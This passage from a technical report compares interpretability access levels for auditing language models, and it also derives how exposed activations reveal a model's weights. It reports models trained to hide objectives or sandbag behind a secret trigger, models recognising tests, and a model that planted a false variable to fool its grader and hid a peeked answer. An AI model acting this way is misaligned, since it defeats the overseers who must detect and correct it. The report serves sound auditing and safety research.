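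Evaluators would also have to read the explanations with suspicion, because a verbaliser is a whole language model that can guess, whereas a probe score is a single dot product. Given a text about Korean historical records, one verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Evaluators want claims about the model's reasoning, but they can't check those by reading the prompt, as they can with claims about the prompt itself. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test, calls odd explanations "implausible" instead of false, because even a strange description might match something in the computation.

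An evaluator could use the reconstructor to partly check an explanation without seeing any activations. They could delete one claim from the explanation and ask the server how much worse the reconstruction became. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

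A researcher can also use the same pair of modules to change an activation by editing its English explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line indicated that it was going to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector. At a high enough strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were garbled. Still, an outsider could run this experiment by exchanging text with a server that kept all the vectors.

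Text explanations can also reveal private training data. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built an autoencoder from a deliberately misaligned model, its explanations sometimes named a fictitious study from that model's training documents, even though the autoencoder's own training did not include those documents. This would help an auditor, but it might expose data that a developer wants to keep private.

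Outsiders can at least practise on open models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and several trained autoencoders, which anyone can try in a browser on Neuronpedia (2026), a website for interpretability tools. Evaluators can use the site to learn how often the method goes wrong before relying on it for a closed model.

### Starting from the weights

Other methods begin with the weight matrices and may not run the model at all. In attention layers, two matrix products determine much of what a head does. Sawant and Krejčí call them the query-key circuit, which sets where a token looks, and the output-value circuit, which sets what it brings back. If *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the vectors of two tokens, written as rows, and *d* is the size of the head, then

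score(*i*, *j*) = *x*ᵢ *W*_Q *W*_Kᵀ *x*ⱼᵀ / √*d*

contribution of token *j* = *x*ⱼ *W*_V *W*_O

A researcher with the weights can multiply *W*_Q by *W*_Kᵀ once and study the product. Multiplying that product on both sides by the model's table of token vectors gives a score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, about 2.5 billion pairs for Pythia.

Induction heads, which continue patterns that have already occurred in the text, show how reading a model's weights differs from watching it run. In an example from Sawant and Krejčí, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The head attends to the word after the first "Aunt", so the model predicts "Sally". The head's activations show that it did this in this particular text. With the weight matrices, including those of the earlier head that records which word came before each token, a researcher can check how well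 the matching works across the entire vocabulary.

The developer could run this analysis and return, say, the fifty strongest pairs for a head. It couldn't return the whole table, because outsiders who know the token vectors could use 589,824 well-chosen scores to solve for the 589,824 entries of the product *W*_Q *W*_Kᵀ, just as they could solve for an activation from probe scores.

Weights can also explain the features of a sparse autoencoder. The usual labels come from texts on which a feature is active, which leaves open what the feature does once it is active. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply the feature's two directions by the model's own matrices:

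| Question about feature *i* | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Which input tokens tend to activate it? | *e*ᵢ *W*_Eᵀ |
| Which output tokens does it promote? | norm(*d*ᵢ) *W*_U |
| How does it change what a token looks for in the next layer? | norm(*d*ᵢ) *W*_Q |
| How does it change how much other tokens attend to this one? | norm(*d*ᵢ) *W*_K |

*W*_E is the table of token vectors, and *W*_U is the matrix that produces the logits. One feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes variants of "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice". By Liu and Deng's criteria, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promote a similarly coherent group of words. Other features may mainly direct attention, which a label based on texts wouldn't reveal.

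Liu and Deng then tested the predictions by removing features from the running model. In 88–100% of comparisons, depending on the model and layer, removing a feature with a coherent group of words changed the logit of its top word more than removing a similar feature without one. An outsider with write access could run the same experiment to find out what a feature promotes, but only one prompt at a time. Liu and Deng get a prediction for every feature from a few matrix multiplications.

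Parameter decomposition splits up the weights themselves. If θ is the full set of weights, the method looks for pieces that add up to it,

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ

such that the model needs only a few of the pieces for any one input. To find out which ones it needs, the researcher removes the others and checks that the output stays the same. Ideally each piece carries out one recognisable job. The developer could run this method, but the results are literally parts of the weights, so it could give outsiders only descriptions of them.

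### Claims about tried inputs and claims about all inputs

The main thing the weights add is the possibility of statements about every input. Take a neuron with two inputs that fires only when

3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 12 > 0

and suppose that the normalisation step before it never lets the vector (*x*₁, *x*₂) be longer than 2. The largest value that 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ can then reach is 5 × 2 = 10, so the neuron never fires, whatever anyone types.

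If a neuron doesn't fire on any of a million prompts, an observer knows only that it hasn't fired yet. If the prompts were a random sample, the observer can be 95% confident that it fires on fewer than about three in a million. This is good evidence about ordinary use, but poor evidence about whether an attacker could find a prompt that makes the neuron fire, or whether someone trained the model to respond to a secret phrase.

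Write access to activations lets a researcher test more cases, including activations that no known prompt produces. But each test covers only one setting of the activations, and a gradient describes the model's behaviour only near one such setting.

Even with the weights, it is hard to establish claims about a large model that hold for every input. The bound for a single neuron is exact, but carrying such bounds through dozens of layers usually makes them too loose to be useful. The table of attention scores describes the first layer, apart from normalisation and the effect of word position. It doesn't carry over to later layers, because their heads receive vectors that earlier blocks have changed. Liu and Deng's word lists cover a feature's direct effect on the output but not its effects through the layers in between. In parameter decomposition, the pieces add up to the weights whatever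 the input, but the claim that each input needs only a few pieces is based on the inputs tested.

### What applied work uses today

A developer could reply that outsiders lose little, since most applied interpretability work now uses activation methods. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, largely supports this. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into components. Over the past year it has turned to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the team wants better monitoring of activations. The team also investigates incidents in which models misbehaved, and explaining these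 often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Outsiders could do much of this work with read and write access to activations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced a similar move away from reverse-engineering by Google DeepMind's interpretability team a year earlier.

Anthropic's researchers hold the weights of the Claude models they study. They used copies of the weights to build natural language autoencoders, and gradients to build the Jacobian lens. Their focus on activation methods is good evidence that these methods are useful, but not evidence of whether outsiders could have built the same tools without the weights.

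Some researchers also think the field gave up on reverse-engineering too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models. If Cammarata is right, examiners may have more use for the weights in future. Shone and Dunlap have already built auditing methods that use the weights to find trained-in behaviour, by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base model.

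For now, hiding the weights seems mainly to prevent outsiders from building their own interpretability tools. They can still investigate a known incident through a good interface if the developer has built the tools and runs them honestly. They would need the weights to certify that no input triggers a particular behaviour, but researchers can't yet do that for a large model even with the weights.

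| Method | Minimum access to build it | Minimum access to use it | What the developer could return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | read, with labelled inputs | read | a score |
| Sparse autoencoder | read, in bulk | read | feature labels and strengths |
| Activation patching | nothing to build | read and write | the change in the logits |
| Steering | read, to find the vector | write | the model's altered answer |
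| Attribution patching | nothing to build | read and gradients | one estimate per place |
| Jacobian lens | gradients | read | a list of concepts |
| Natural language autoencoder | weights, to make the two copies | read, plus write for steering | an explanation in words |
| Products of attention matrices | nothing to build | weights | a limited number of scores |
| Features explained from weights | read, for the sparse autoencoder | weights | word lists and attention effects |
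| Parameter decomposition | weights | weights | descriptions of the pieces |

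## What access to internals has revealed that outputs did not

Researchers can test whether access to a model's internals reveals more than its outputs by giving the model a hidden objective and having teams with different levels of access look for it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such an auditing game in 2025, using a specially trained version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, its creators first trained it on synthetic documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The documents listed 52 preferences supposedly common to all reward models (the models that score answers during reinforcement learning). These ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as an aversion to sending people to a doctor. The creators then taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to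 conceal that it was doing so. Anyone who asks for a few recipes will notice the chocolate, but it is harder to discover that the model adds it because it does whatever it expects a reward model to score highly.

Auditors who worked this out in the early experiments relied on the training data, which contained the Oxford documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that some interpretability tools helped by leading auditors back to that data. For example, an AI agent that Trenton Bricken and colleagues assigned to the job succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the Oxford documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful autoencoder was essentially a complicated search engine for incriminating data. If so, these results support opening the training record more than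 exposing inference. Under partial privacy, an outsider would have had neither the documents nor an autoencoder trained on them.

### Finding the objective without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested whether activations could replace the missing data. They trained a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, and a sparse autoencoder, both only on generic text. As the auditor, they used an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because that model didn't know about the original game. The agent could always talk to the model it was auditing, and in different runs it could also use one of the autoencoders or search the training data. It won if its final report established that the audited model knew that its habits were documented flaws of reward models.

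With the natural language autoencoder and no training data, the agent won 12–15% of the time, according to Anthropic's summary. Without the autoencoder, it won less than 3% of the time, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the explanations of the activations across the response, and found a phrase such as "known reward model biases". The autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent discovered. Conversation was enough to find the habits, and the activations helped connect them to a cause.

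At a win rate of 15%, most audits still failed, and the training data was a better source when the agent searched the right part of it. Agents that had only the pretraining corpus often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once, so the autoencoder added nothing. Agents that also had the data from later training did worse, because they expected to find the cause there and mostly searched that data. The autoencoder did help those agents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from internals, which an earlier version had undervalued. The change seems fair, but together with the new auditor it rules out a direct comparison with Bricken's results.

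The agent needed only read access during the audit, but the verbaliser had started as a copy of the misaligned model's weights, so it already had some implicit knowledge of the Oxford documents. The autoencoder also had to be at the right layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put it just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained one two-thirds of the way through the model, its explanations named individual preferences but never mentioned reward models. An outsider with only exposed inference couldn't have built this tool, but could have carried out the same audit if the developer had run the tool at a suitable layer.

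### Suspicions that the model doesn't write down

The most cited findings from internals concern models that recognise tests. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, its good behaviour is poor evidence about how it will act elsewhere. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report published with the model, compares what the model wrote with what a verbaliser made of its activations. The data came from automated audits, in which another AI model takes the target through invented scenarios. Anthropic left out transcripts that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. It then applied the verbaliser to the colon after the word "Assistant", just before each response. The card and *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of it, give this breakdown:

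| Signs that the model recognised a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| Only in the explanation of its activations | 6.5% |
| Only in what it wrote | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

The model wrote about being tested in 1.1% of turns, while the verbaliser indicated suspicion of a test in 6.8%. An evaluator who read only the text would have missed most of the apparent cases. But the verbaliser also missed nearly three-quarters of the turns in which the model wrote that it was in a test. It read only one token, from before the response began, so the suspicion may have arisen later in some of those turns. A verbaliser explanation that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model has no suspicion.

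Anthropic estimated the rate of false alarms from 465 transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code, its programming tool. Seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%) showed signs of test awareness. If that rate applied to the audits, false alarms would make up only a small part of the 6.8%. Anthropic acknowledges in the card that it may not apply, because the audits involved much higher stakes than ordinary programming. In one audit, a credit union's customer hinted at suicide, and the verbaliser's explanation described the conversation as "an AI safety test scenario". Programming sessions can't establish how often the verbaliser would describe a conversation with a real customer in distress the same way.

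Anthropic also built a linear probe for test awareness, but it was noisy and its results correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's. At least one of the two was therefore measuring something other than test awareness much of the time. Anthropic had more confidence in the transcripts that both flagged.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured Claude Opus 4.6 differently. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if the explanation of any of them mentioned a test. On a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while programming, 16% of transcripts were test-aware by this measure, although the model never wrote that it suspected anything. The figure was 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where some explanations named the benchmark, and below 1% for real conversations on claude.ai. The 16% is a share of transcripts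 from one test, while Mythos Preview's 6.5% is a share of turns across many scenarios, so comparing them doesn't show whether awareness is rising or falling from one model to the next.

Counting a transcript on the strength of one token in 50 also magnifies small error rates. If an explanation wrongly mentioned a test once in a thousand times, the share of transcripts flagged by mistake would be

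1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' control, 2 of 50 Claude Code transcripts were flagged, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4% as an approximate noise floor. The flagged rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote about being tested.

Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measurement changed when the belief should have changed. Steering the model towards test awareness raised the measurement on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to sound more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within noise. This is decent evidence that the explanations track something related to the belief, but it doesn't make 16%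 a measure of how often the model believes it's in a test. On a test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, the method detected less awareness than the model expressed in its written response, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long.

As in the auditing game, the result came from read access, using a tool that required the weights to build. An outsider would also need the developer's help with the controls, which used private conversations with real users and staff. More recent models raise the same issue. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model's rates of test awareness as significant and "not always verbalized".

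### Changing the suspicion

To establish that test awareness affects behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness as well as measure it. In an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed three directions in the activations, related to being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. As a control, it suppressed unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it. Suppressing the first three directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while the controls had smaller or no significant effects.

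The increase came mostly from the model cooperating more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with its test awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did normally. The experiment required write access to activations at every layer. An outsider could have run it through a steerable endpoint that included the control directions, without seeing any activations or weights.

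The experiment on OpenAI's o3 produced a larger effect without using activations. As described earlier, o3's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when Apollo Research removed passages in which the model reasoned that it might be in a test. When Apollo inserted such passages instead, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Removing text could change the model's behaviour simply by disrupting its reasoning, but disruption alone wouldn't easily explain why adding text lowered the rate.

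An interface could have produced this result only if it let Apollo edit the reasoning text, but it could have done so even if it hid every activation. The method can't be applied to the 6.5% of Mythos Preview's turns where only the activations pointed to a suspicion, because the reasoning text in those turns contained no sentence to delete.

### Explaining behaviour that was already visible

In several cases the outputs revealed a problem and the internals helped to explain it. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such transcripts, and in each, the explanations generated from the model's internals mentioned the reply's language well before the model used it. In one, a user in distress mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The explanations had mentioned Russian before the vodka came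 up, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't prevent the switch. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not, and they then found such examples in the training data. Under partial privacy, an outsider who could read the internals could have formed the same hypothesis, but would have had to ask the developer to check it.

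Another case could easily have passed for dishonesty. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. According to the explanations, it had worked out 491 before it used the calculator, and a gradient-based analysis supported this. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read as the model noticing the mismatch rather than planning to deceive. An outsider with read access and a finished verbaliser could have obtained the explanations, but would have needed gradients for the second analysis.

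Internals added less in other episodes. Mythos Preview, told not to use macros in a task, used one anyway and put a variable called "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Anyone reading the script can see that the label is false. The explanations described the variable as a trick to fool whoever was grading the work, but Anthropic didn't test whether thoughts about a grader had caused the model to add it. In another episode, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task and widened its margin of error so that the result wouldn't look suspicious. It wrote this plan in its reasoning, so an examiner with the reasoning text already had the main evidence.

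### When the internals didn't help

Auditors in the Marks game knew that the model was hiding something. The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game that included models that were hiding nothing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they concealed how capable they were. The red team trained these two, both versions of Llama 3.3 70B, to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. It also gave some of the models odd habits to cause false alarms.

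A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers. In phase one they spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts, and applying linear probes for deception. The rules in that phase banned gradients and further training. Phase two added 80 hours and allowed training. The percentages below are the blue team's stated confidence that each model was sandbagging. The team probably exaggerated its confidence because the rules rewarded confident answers.

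| Model | What it really was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | honest, switches languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | honest, a small model padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in phase one and two in phase two, so random guessing would probably have done better. After phase one, they recommended Cedar as the only model safe to deploy.

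Probes were arguably the blue team's best method in phase one. They gave Cedar clearly higher deception scores than the trusted comparison model across many tasks. But the blue team couldn't confirm that the probes were measuring deception, so the team relied mostly on transcripts and prompting, which misled them. They had reason to be careful with the probes, which didn't work at all on Oak and also responded to Baobab's double negatives, as the red team had hoped. The probes also scored Maple too high because the blue team had compared it with too small a sample of ordinary conversations.

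Fine-tuning on a single correct answer worked much better. It brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model the team tried it on, which is how they caught Cedar. They ran out of time to try it on Oak for the hacking tasks, but in a later test it raised Oak's accuracy on those tasks by about 35 percentage points. It also gave false alarms, since it raised the score of Baobab, an honest model, by 10 points on a set of science questions.

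The blue team held the weights throughout, but everything they did in phase one needed only read access. An outsider with exposed inference could have run the same analysis and would probably have done just as badly. Fine-tuning exposed Cedar, but it changes the weights, which an interface limited to inference doesn't allow. A developer could fine-tune the model on its own servers and return only the new model's answers, so even this result doesn't require handing over the weights. After the game, both teams tried sparse autoencoders, probes trained specifically on sandbagging, and adding noise to activations, but found no strong evidence that any of these would have won it.

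Probes have also done poorly against models trained to lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared four lie detectors. Two were activation probes, one used the probabilities of the target model's answers to unrelated questions, and one was a language model that read the target's written reasoning. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

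| Detector | What it uses | Score on trained-in lying |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | activations | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | activations after asking the model whether it lied | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | output probabilities | 0.50 |
| Reasoning reader | written reasoning | 0.82 |

The detectors had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 when the models were prompted to lie. Their scores dropped on 13 models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide something, such as knowing the user's gender. The monitor that read the models' reasoning had an advantage, because the researchers had built these models to discuss their secret in their reasoning and deny it in their answers. It would find nothing if a model also kept the secret out of its reasoning. The result therefore doesn't prove that reading text works better than reading activations in general, but it shows that probes that work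 on prompted lies can fail badly on trained ones.

Other comparisons gave similar results. In an experiment on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers fine-tuned open-weight models to judge whether they had just lied. They measured how reliably each detector ranked a lie above an honest answer, where 0.5 is again chance. The score rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie, but was only about 0.70–0.75 on new kinds. Asking a larger model, with no special training, often worked better. FAR.AI's deception team had argued in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that internals are the more promising route because output monitoring has structural limits. That may prove right, but it isn't true of the probes tested so far.

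Outsiders can build these probes with read access, so hidden weights aren't what limits the probes. In summer 2026, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* invited teams to build lie detectors with both black-box and white-box access. The research group EleutherAI, one of 19 entrants, tried hundreds of versions on models of 27 to 120 billion parameters.

Sparse autoencoders have a weaker record than probes in these audits. In the reward-model game, they didn't reliably raise the win rate, whether or not the agent had the training data. They found features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected those habits. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, a study of Llama 3.3 70B, found that detectors based on sparse autoencoder features performed worse than its best probes. Features can also look more important than they are. When Guo and colleagues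 picked features by how strongly their activity predicted the answer, those predictions typically overstated the effect of a small change by a factor of more than a hundred.

### Missing answers and false alarms

To test a lie detector, researchers need statements that a model makes while believing the opposite. Cooney and colleagues point out that this requirement is circular, because proving what the model believes is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies they can expose some other way, which may be easier to detect. Cooney and colleagues also checked seven families of models that others had trained to deceive, and for most families found little evidence that the models believed anything different from what they stated.

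A model trained to answer badly unless it sees a password may do so by reflex, without believing that it's hiding anything, and Cooney and colleagues think most such models probably work this way. If Oak worked this way, the deception probe may have failed in the sandbagging game because there was no deception to detect. Asking the model wouldn't settle the matter either. The red team made both sandbaggers from Llama 3.3 70B, and when Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of that model yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and similar misconduct, it falsely confessed on 17–27% of them.

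Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose a detector is right 82% of the time on both lies and honest answers, and that 100 of 10,000 answers are lies. It flags 82 lies and 1,782 honest answers (18% of 9,900), so only about 4% of the flagged answers are lies. An examiner could still use the flags to choose which transcripts to read, but a single flag wouldn't be enough evidence to accuse a model of lying.

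Researchers disagree about how training affects how often a verbaliser invents details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training went on. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that explanations from the same basic method became more useful for predicting behaviour but added more unsupported details. Chen's alternative models the range of activations that would fit an explanation, instead of predicting a single one, and uses that model to train the verbaliser. On three families of open models, this kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

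In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested verbalisers on auditing tasks such as catching a model that had made something up without saying so. Every score improved early in the verbalisers' training, but some later fell. Scores also improved when they extended the method to use activations from several layers and tokens and to make fewer false claims. A developer that runs a verbaliser for outsiders has to choose when to stop training it and which layers to use, and outsiders who receive only the explanations can't tell what a different choice would have revealed.

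## How exposed activations give away the weights

A developer could remove these doubts by showing outsiders every activation and letting them build their own tools, but this would also reveal the weights. Most of a transformer's weights are in linear layers, which multiply a vector of activations by a fixed matrix. Anyone who sees enough of a layer's input and output vectors can calculate its matrix by solving linear equations.

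### Solving for one layer

Put the layer's input vectors for several tokens into a matrix *X*, with one row per token, and the matching outputs into a matrix *Y*. If *W* is the weight matrix, then

*Y* = *XW*

The observer knows *X* and *Y* and wants *W*. Once *X* has as many independent rows as the layer has inputs, only one matrix fits:

*W* = *X*⁺*Y*

Rows are independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. *X*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *X*. When *X* is square and its rows are independent, *X*⁺ is the ordinary inverse. When there are more tokens than needed to solve for *W*, using *X*⁺ gives the *W* with the smallest total squared error.

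Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and suppose that an observer has recorded two tokens:

```
X = | 1  2 |      Y = | 2  -1 |
    | 3  1 |          | 6   2 |
```

Call the first column of *W* (*p*, *q*). The first column of *Y* then gives two equations:

*p* + 2*q* = 2

3*p* + *q* = 6

These have the solution *p* = 2, *q* = 0. For the second column (*r*, *s*), the equations are *r* + 2*s* = −1 and 3*r* + *s* = 2, so *r* = 1 and *s* = −1. The observer now has the whole layer:

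```
W = | 2   1 |
    | 0  -1 |
```

The out-of-order calls in NNsight, described earlier, let a user recover a layer by choosing its inputs. A user can also recover a layer from its exposed inputs and outputs, using only read access and ordinary text. Designers of secure inference systems know this well. *SLIP-SEC* (2025), which proposes splitting a model between two parties, describes a naive protocol that exposes each layer's input and output, and rejects it for this reason. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) calls a plain linear layer naturally weak against extraction.

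The calculation fails if the observer records too few tokens. With only the first token, the matrix [[0, −1], [1, 0]] would fit just as well, because it also turns (1, 2) into (2, −1). But it would turn (3, 1) into (1, −3) instead of (6, 2). *Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses the general version of this argument. If there are fewer queries than the layer has inputs, some direction is orthogonal to every query, and the weights can change along it without changing any output the observer has seen.

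The system in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) relies on a shortage of equations to protect a cloud company's weights from its customers. During setup, a secure machine controlled by the customer receives a layer's outputs for fewer test vectors than the layer has inputs, so infinitely many weight matrices fit. Once the system is running, however, the same machine also handles the layer's true input and output for every token. After enough tokens, it has enough equations to solve for the weights, which stay secret only because of restrictions on the software the machine can run.

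### How many tokens a whole transformer takes

Each of the 12 blocks in Pythia 160M contains these matrices:

| Matrix | Inputs | Outputs | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | 768 | 2,304 | 1,769,472 |
| Attention output | 768 | 768 | 589,824 |
| Feed-forward, first | 768 | 3,072 | 2,359,296 |
| Feed-forward, second | 3,072 | 768 | 2,359,296 |

That makes 48 matrices with about 85 million weights. Each token passes through all of them, so it adds one row to the equations for every matrix. The observer therefore needs only as many independent tokens as the widest layer has inputs. For Pythia 160M this is 3,072 tokens, or roughly 2,300 words of text.

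The earlier estimate of 16,000 tokens counted only the residual stream. If the observer can see the inputs and outputs of every linear layer, far fewer tokens are enough, and they can be sure of recovering the matrices. Larger models don't offer much more protection, because doubling the width of every layer quadruples the number of weights but only doubles the number of tokens needed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the widest layer has 14,336 inputs, so a little over 14,000 tokens would be enough to recover the weights in the model's blocks.

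The table of token vectors at the bottom of the model is an exception. The model looks these vectors up, so an observer can read one directly whenever a new token appears. To copy Pythia's whole table, they would need to see each of its about 50,000 tokens once.

Recovering weights this way involves more data than copying the file. The inputs and outputs of Pythia 160M's 48 matrices come to 147,456 numbers per token, or about 450 million for 3,072 tokens, which is five times the number of weights in the blocks. Bau's proposed download limits would therefore slow the method at least as much as they would slow a direct copy. Outsiders who could run their own code on the server could solve the equations there and avoid downloading the extra data, but they would still have to download the weights.

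### What complicates the calculation

Many linear layers also add a bias, a fixed vector *b*, so that *Y* = *XW* + *b*. An observer can recover *b* along with *W* by appending a 1 to every row of *X*, which makes *b* an extra row of *W*. This takes one more token than recovering *W* from a layer without a bias.

Normalisation makes recovery only slightly harder. If the interface shows activations after this step, it adds no difficulty. If it shows them only before, the observer can do most of the rescaling themselves, but won't know the learned multiplier that the model applies to each position in the vector. Multiplying input 5 by some number has the same effect as multiplying row 5 of *W* by it, so the observer recovers the multipliers and *W* merged into one matrix, which works just as well. The version of normalisation in GPT-2 and Pythia also subtracts the average, so before the multipliers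 are applied, the 768 numbers always add up to zero. At most 767 of the observed inputs can therefore be linearly independent, which leaves the observer one equation short. That equation would describe how the layer responds to a part of the input that is always zero, so a copy works without it.

Rounding can cause real trouble when the tokens are too similar. Suppose that the second token in the example had been (1.01, 2) instead of (3, 1). The equations for the first column would be

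*p* + 2*q* = 2

1.01*p* + 2*q* = 2.02

and the answer would still be *p* = 2, *q* = 0. But if the interface rounded 2.02 to 2.0, the answer would become *p* = 0, *q* = 1. A rounding error of 1% has replaced the weights with completely different ones. Observers can reduce the problem by recording many more tokens than the minimum, choosing varied text, and ignoring directions in which the inputs hardly vary.

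*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used effective rank to measure how much activations vary in practice. For a model of width 768, the effective rank is 768 if activations vary equally in every direction, and close to 1 if nearly all the variation lies along one. In a middle layer of Pythia 160M, it was 662 for the residual stream and 434 for the attention outputs. The lower figure doesn't protect the attention output matrix, because calculating a matrix's weights requires variety in its inputs, and the attention outputs are its outputs. The residual stream, which is normalised and then fed into most of the linear layers, usually had an effective rank of around 90% of the width. It was much lower in some cases, such as 2,000 out of 4,096 when Qwen3-8B processed code.

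A low effective rank means that some directions are weak, though, not missing. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, every direction in the residual stream was at least 1% as strong as the strongest, and Wang and colleagues give 1% as the resolution of bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. They left out rare, extremely large activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two directions account for 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of some models with very large activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B. An observer could also leave out the tokens with these activations, so this seems more of a nuisance than a defence.

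Neurons that never fire are a more lasting obstacle. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to keep most neurons inactive, in which more than 30% of the feed-forward neurons stayed silent throughout a training step of about a million tokens. A silent neuron puts a column of zeros into *X*, so the equations contain no information about its outgoing weights. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out that changing those weights doesn't affect what the model does as long as the neuron stays inactive. More generally, *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) notes that two quite different matrices can give nearly identical outputs if they agree on the activations the model actually produces. The difference would hardly matter to a competitor, but it might matter to an auditor, because the copy would be wrong about any neuron that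 fires only on a secret trigger phrase.

Different weights can also compute exactly the same function, as in the earlier example of swapping two neurons. Attention layers allow more changes of this kind. Multiplying a head's query matrix by a number and dividing its key matrix by the same number leaves every attention score unchanged (Kim, 2026, *Same Function, Different Gradients*). *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) adds that attention heads can swap places, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to rotate the entire residual stream and adjust the matrices to match.

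An observer who sees only the attention scores can't tell these versions of the weights apart. An observer who sees the queries can, because doubling the query matrix doubles the queries. Someone who sees the inputs and outputs of every layer can therefore calculate the developer's actual weights, except for rounding error and any directions that the inputs never used.

### When only the residual stream is visible

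Much of the research described so far uses only the residual stream between blocks. *Y* = *XW* no longer relates one observed point to the next, because normalisation, the attention softmax and each neuron's activation function all come between them and are nonlinear.

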